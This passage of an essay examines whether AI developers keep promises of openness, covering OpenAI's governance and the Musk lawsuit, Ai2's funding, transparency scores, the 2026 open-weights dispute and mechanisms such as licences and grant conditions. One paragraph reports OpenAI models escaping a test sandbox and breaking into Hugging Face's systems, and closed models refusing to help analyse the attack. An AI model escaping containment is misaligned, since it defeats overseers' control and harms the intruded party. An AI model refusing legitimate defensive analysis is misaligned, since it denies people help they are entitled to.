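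In January 2016, weeks after the launch, research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". According to VentureBeat, Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

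Sutskever may have sincerely thought that openness was right for the time. His plan resembles the one Bostrom described a year later, in which a developer starts open and closes when the stakes rise. But people who gave money or took jobs because of the public promise couldn't know that two of the founders already expected it to lapse. They found out in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

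OpenAI says it realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing. As a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors, far below the $1 billion pledged.

The public got its first clear warning in 2018, when OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It expected to share more of its research on safety, policy and standards. Because this was a forecast, nobody could enforce it in either direction. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, so a reader would not have expected it to withhold research to stay ahead of competitors.

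In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model on safety grounds and set up its profit-making company. In March 2023, the GPT-4 Technical Report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was, for the moment, the more important reason. Outsiders could see that these details were missing but had no right to them.

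### The restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as the interests of shareholders. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors.

Fortune (2026) reports that the non-profit's tax return for 2024 described its mission without the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability, noticed the change. Public filings can therefore expose a shift in purpose, but slowly. This return came out in November 2025, a month after the restructuring.

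The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises the deal. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the non-profit's board can delay or stop a release. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October 2026.

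These terms protect safety much better than they protect publication. The agreements oblige the company to adopt the 2018 Charter as its principles, but in that document OpenAI forecast that it would publish less. In April 2026 OpenAI issued a second set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) found that the 2018 text put a duty to humanity first, while the new one puts more weight on society learning to live with each new level of AI. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to say whether it still stands by the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI.

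### A lawsuit that ended on the calendar

Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, which is a duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

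After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off date for the first claim was 5 August 2021, exactly three years before Musk filed the case in federal court. Because of that finding, the jurors didn't have to consider whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and no court has decided that question since.

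Musk said he would appeal. He would normally have to wait for the whole case to end, because antitrust claims in it are still pending, so he asked the judge to make the first part final early. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written after 10 August, reports that she had not done so, that Musk had not filed an appeal, and that she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only his intention to appeal. A separate case by Musk's companies against OpenAI goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, but it concerns competition between chatbots, not OpenAI's founding purpose.

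Time limits on lawsuits favour an organisation that retreats from openness gradually. The first small step gives a donor little to sue over, and by the time the change is obvious, the deadline may have passed. Donors should therefore write down what would count as a breach and check for it every year.

The case did bring out information that nobody had been required to publish. Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its questions had held up releases on other occasions. Outsiders still don't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

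### Ai2 loses people but keeps publishing

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. He said the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was a good use of philanthropic money.

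Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi along with Olmo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna, who led work on models that handle images, and chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht. Unnamed sources told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general yearly funding with funding for projects that Ai2 would have to propose. The fund was expected to favor practical uses of AI over open models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Both accounts could be true, since the fund could leave Ai2's mission unchanged and still stop paying for the most expensive part of it.

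Ai2 had funding for all its 2026 programmes, including a separate five-year award announced in August 2025. The award consists of $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from NVIDIA (Ai2, 2025), an average of about $30 million a year to be shared with four universities. It would cover many training runs like Olmo 3's, at $2.75 million each, but it is far less than the billions Hilf mentioned.

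Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for the Olmo models, left Ai2 later in the year. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he praises the institute and says it has plenty of resources for good research. He also says that he never got another large post-training project started after Olmo 3, and that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the companies' recipes as they have ever been.

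Ai2 went on publishing, beginning a week of four open releases with Olmicro on 30 November. It said the others would cover agents for deep research and web navigation, and a multimodal model (one that handles more than text). DR Tulu 2 followed on 1 December. Outsiders can verify this part of the promise by downloading the files. The downloads don't show whether Ai2 can still build a model on the scale of Olmo 3 32B, because it deliberately made the Olmicro models small. A better test will be whether Ai2 releases another large model with its data, and how far that model trails the best open-weight ones.

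A donor should respond differently to the two cases. More money would probably help Ai2, because it still wants to publish and mainly lacks staff and computing power. More money would not have led OpenAI to publish the details of GPT-4, because it already had them and had decided to keep them secret. Before giving, a donor can ask which of a developer's existing files remain unpublished and why. If the answer is "we haven't had time to clean up the data", a grant may fix the problem.

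### How secrets get into a non-profit

A non-profit can become secretive without deciding to, because it often accepts confidentiality in return for something it needs. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its helpline records to the non-profit behind the medicines chatbot, on condition that nobody publishes them or names the chain. The records would make the chatbot safer. But outsiders could no longer search all the training data, and they couldn't ask whether the chatbot favours the medicines the chain sells. Epoch accepted a similar condition when it agreed not to reveal OpenAI's part in FrontierMath without permission.

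Licensed text causes the same problem, because a publisher may let a developer train on its books but not redistribute them. Unlicensed text gives the developer a reason to hide its sources. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes in argmin's *Public Intelligence* that the public learned about companies' use of pirated books through lawsuits. A fully open developer gives its critics that evidence on the day of release, so it faces a legal risk that a secretive rival can put off for years. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to publish less.

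Donated computing can come with conditions too. A chip maker might lend early hardware but forbid the developer to report how fast it runs, leaving the training logs incomplete. Even without such a condition, a developer might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the supplier. NVIDIA, which supports both Ai2 and LawZero, currently has a commercial reason to favour open models, because people who download them need chips to run them. A non-profit that relies on this incentive would be vulnerable if NVIDIA's business changed.

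Competition for staff weakens the commitment to openness more slowly. Lambert writes that he came close to joining a company and doesn't blame colleagues who do. When researchers leave, they take knowledge that no release contains, such as how to recognise a failing training run early. If the non-profit tries to match the companies' pay, it needs income, and a product that earns income gives it a reason to withhold details of its work. OpenAI needed money more for computing than for salaries, but it ended up with the same incentive.

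Rivals can also use open work and give nothing back. Suppose an open developer and a closed one each discover improvements worth 5 points a year on a benchmark. The closed developer adopts the open one's discoveries as soon as they appear, so it gains 10 points a year while the open developer gains 5. After three years the closed developer leads by 15 points, although both teams did equally good research. Real improvements don't add up so neatly, and some of the closed developer's secrets leak, but the example shows why an open developer finds it hard to stay near the front.

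A share-alike licence, which lets people distribute changed versions only on the same terms, can oblige rivals to share some improved code, but it can't stop them from reading about an idea and writing their own code for it. Free use isn't always a loss to the non-profit, though. Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure and was delighted to meet graduate students who were building on Olmo. A non-profit that measures itself by what others learn from its models can fall behind on benchmarks and still do its job, unless it has promised donors a place at the frontier.

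Some confidentiality is worth accepting, particularly when it protects patients. The non-profit can limit the loss of openness by publishing a list of its confidentiality agreements, with the other party's name, the subject and the end date of each. If a partner won't allow its name on the list, the board should approve the exception and disclose that the agreement exists.

### The rest of the industry is disclosing less

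The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), found that the average score had dropped to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how people use their models after release.

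The evidence supports a decline, but the 18-point drop overstates it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several questions harder and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Leaving those two out of the 13 companies raises the average to about 45, so low-scoring newcomers account for part of the fall and harder questions for some of the rest. Only seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six and may have missed things that a company could have pointed out.

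Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies scored. Wan and colleagues disclose this, and say that they had already finalized the scores and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's work. The index also counts what companies disclose without checking whether it is true, and the 2025 edition covers no non-profit developer. A donor could still ask a non-profit the same 100 questions every year. A falling score would be an early sign that the developer was retreating from openness, which its mission statement might not show.

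### The 2026 dispute over open models

In July 2026 the American government was considering sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models.

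Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in open models that they would miss in closed ones. They asked the government to pay for shared computing and training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

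Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never asked for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wanted limits on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy American models by training on their answers, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that in biology an attacker with a capable model might work quickly, while a defence could take years. His argument matches Shevlane and Dafoe's view that the balance depends on whether a defence exists and can spread.

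Both sides could cite an incident from that month. During tests, OpenAI's models escaped from their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help, so it used open models on its own machines. But the attack shows what a capable model can do when its controls are weak, and nobody can monitor the copies of an open model.

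Both sides stood to gain from what they recommended. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so free competing models threatened their income. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the evidence than to who signed the letter.

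OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting open-weight models within days, and it had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI could sign it while also warning officials about such models because the letter doesn't commit signatories to release anything. The government backed off from the bans for the moment, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's August framework left out open models.

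The letter is mostly about weights. Recht welcomed it but wanted the signatories to support open code and open training data too, which would require new copyright rules. Non-profits such as Ai2 have the most to gain from that change because they already publish their data.

### Ways to bind an organisation

A developer that intends to stay open can give other people the power to enforce that commitment. The usual ways of doing this differ mostly in who holds the power and whether they would use it.

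| Means | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Charter or stated purpose | The board and the state's attorney general; rarely the public | Vague wording, or an amendment by the board |
| Conditions on a donation | The donor, if the contract says so | The donor loses interest, misses the deadline to sue, or wants something else |
| Permanent licence on past releases | Anyone who has a copy, as a defence if the developer objects | It doesn't cover the next model, and the only copies may disappear |
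| State oversight of charities | The attorney general or charity regulator | Few staff, other priorities, and a settlement that leaves openness out |
| Board seats for outsiders | The directors, by voting or dismissing managers | Overlapping boards, dependence on managers for information, and threats by staff to leave |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | The employee, in court or through a regulator | The law may not cover a broken promise to publish |

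The licence is the most reliable safeguard because it does not depend on anyone's continued goodwill. Apache 2.0 grants rights that the developer cannot withdraw from people who keep to its terms. If Ai2 closed, anyone with the Olmo 3 files could keep using and sharing them. The licence is of little use if the only copy of the files is on the developer's own website, so a university library or another independent host should keep one.

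Donors have the most influence before they pay. A donor who has already paid must sue to get the money back, as Musk found, but one who pays in stages can stop. This power also lets a donor push a non-profit away from openness. If the Fund for Science and Technology does choose Ai2's projects one by one, it can stop paying for open models without breaking any promise. A developer is safer with several donors whose contracts all require publication.

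OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but couldn't use it without losing the organisation. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The 2025 agreements were meant to make the board more independent by requiring a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the non-profit's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not named one. It also found no public sign that the safety committee, whose members serve part-time, had its own staff.

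Employees are usually the first to learn that a developer has broken its commitment to openness. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the rule. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law itself. An employee who reveals that a non-profit has quietly stopped publishing its training data may have no such protection, because stopping is often legal, so the employment contract would have to provide it.

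A small developer can combine several of these measures. Suppose the non-profit with the medicines chatbot receives a grant of $3 million. The grant contract could require the non-profit to post the weights, the code and all the data it may legally share within 90 days of putting a new model on its website, under a permanent licence. The donor would hold back $750,000 until someone outside the non-profit had downloaded the files and confirmed they were complete. If the board wanted to withhold a file for safety, it would have to publish its reason and show the file to an auditor. Staff could report a missed deadline directly to the donor without risking their jobs.

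That would probably prevent neglect, since $750,000 would pay for a lot of data cleaning. It wouldn't stop a board that had been offered $10 million for exclusive use of the next model. To protect against that, the non-profit could deposit its files with a library as it trains the model, and grant the library a licence to publish them after 90 days. The library would hold back only what the auditor agreed was dangerous. The board could still refuse to deposit the files, but the library would notice within weeks and could tell the donor before the non-profit had signed anything with the buyer.
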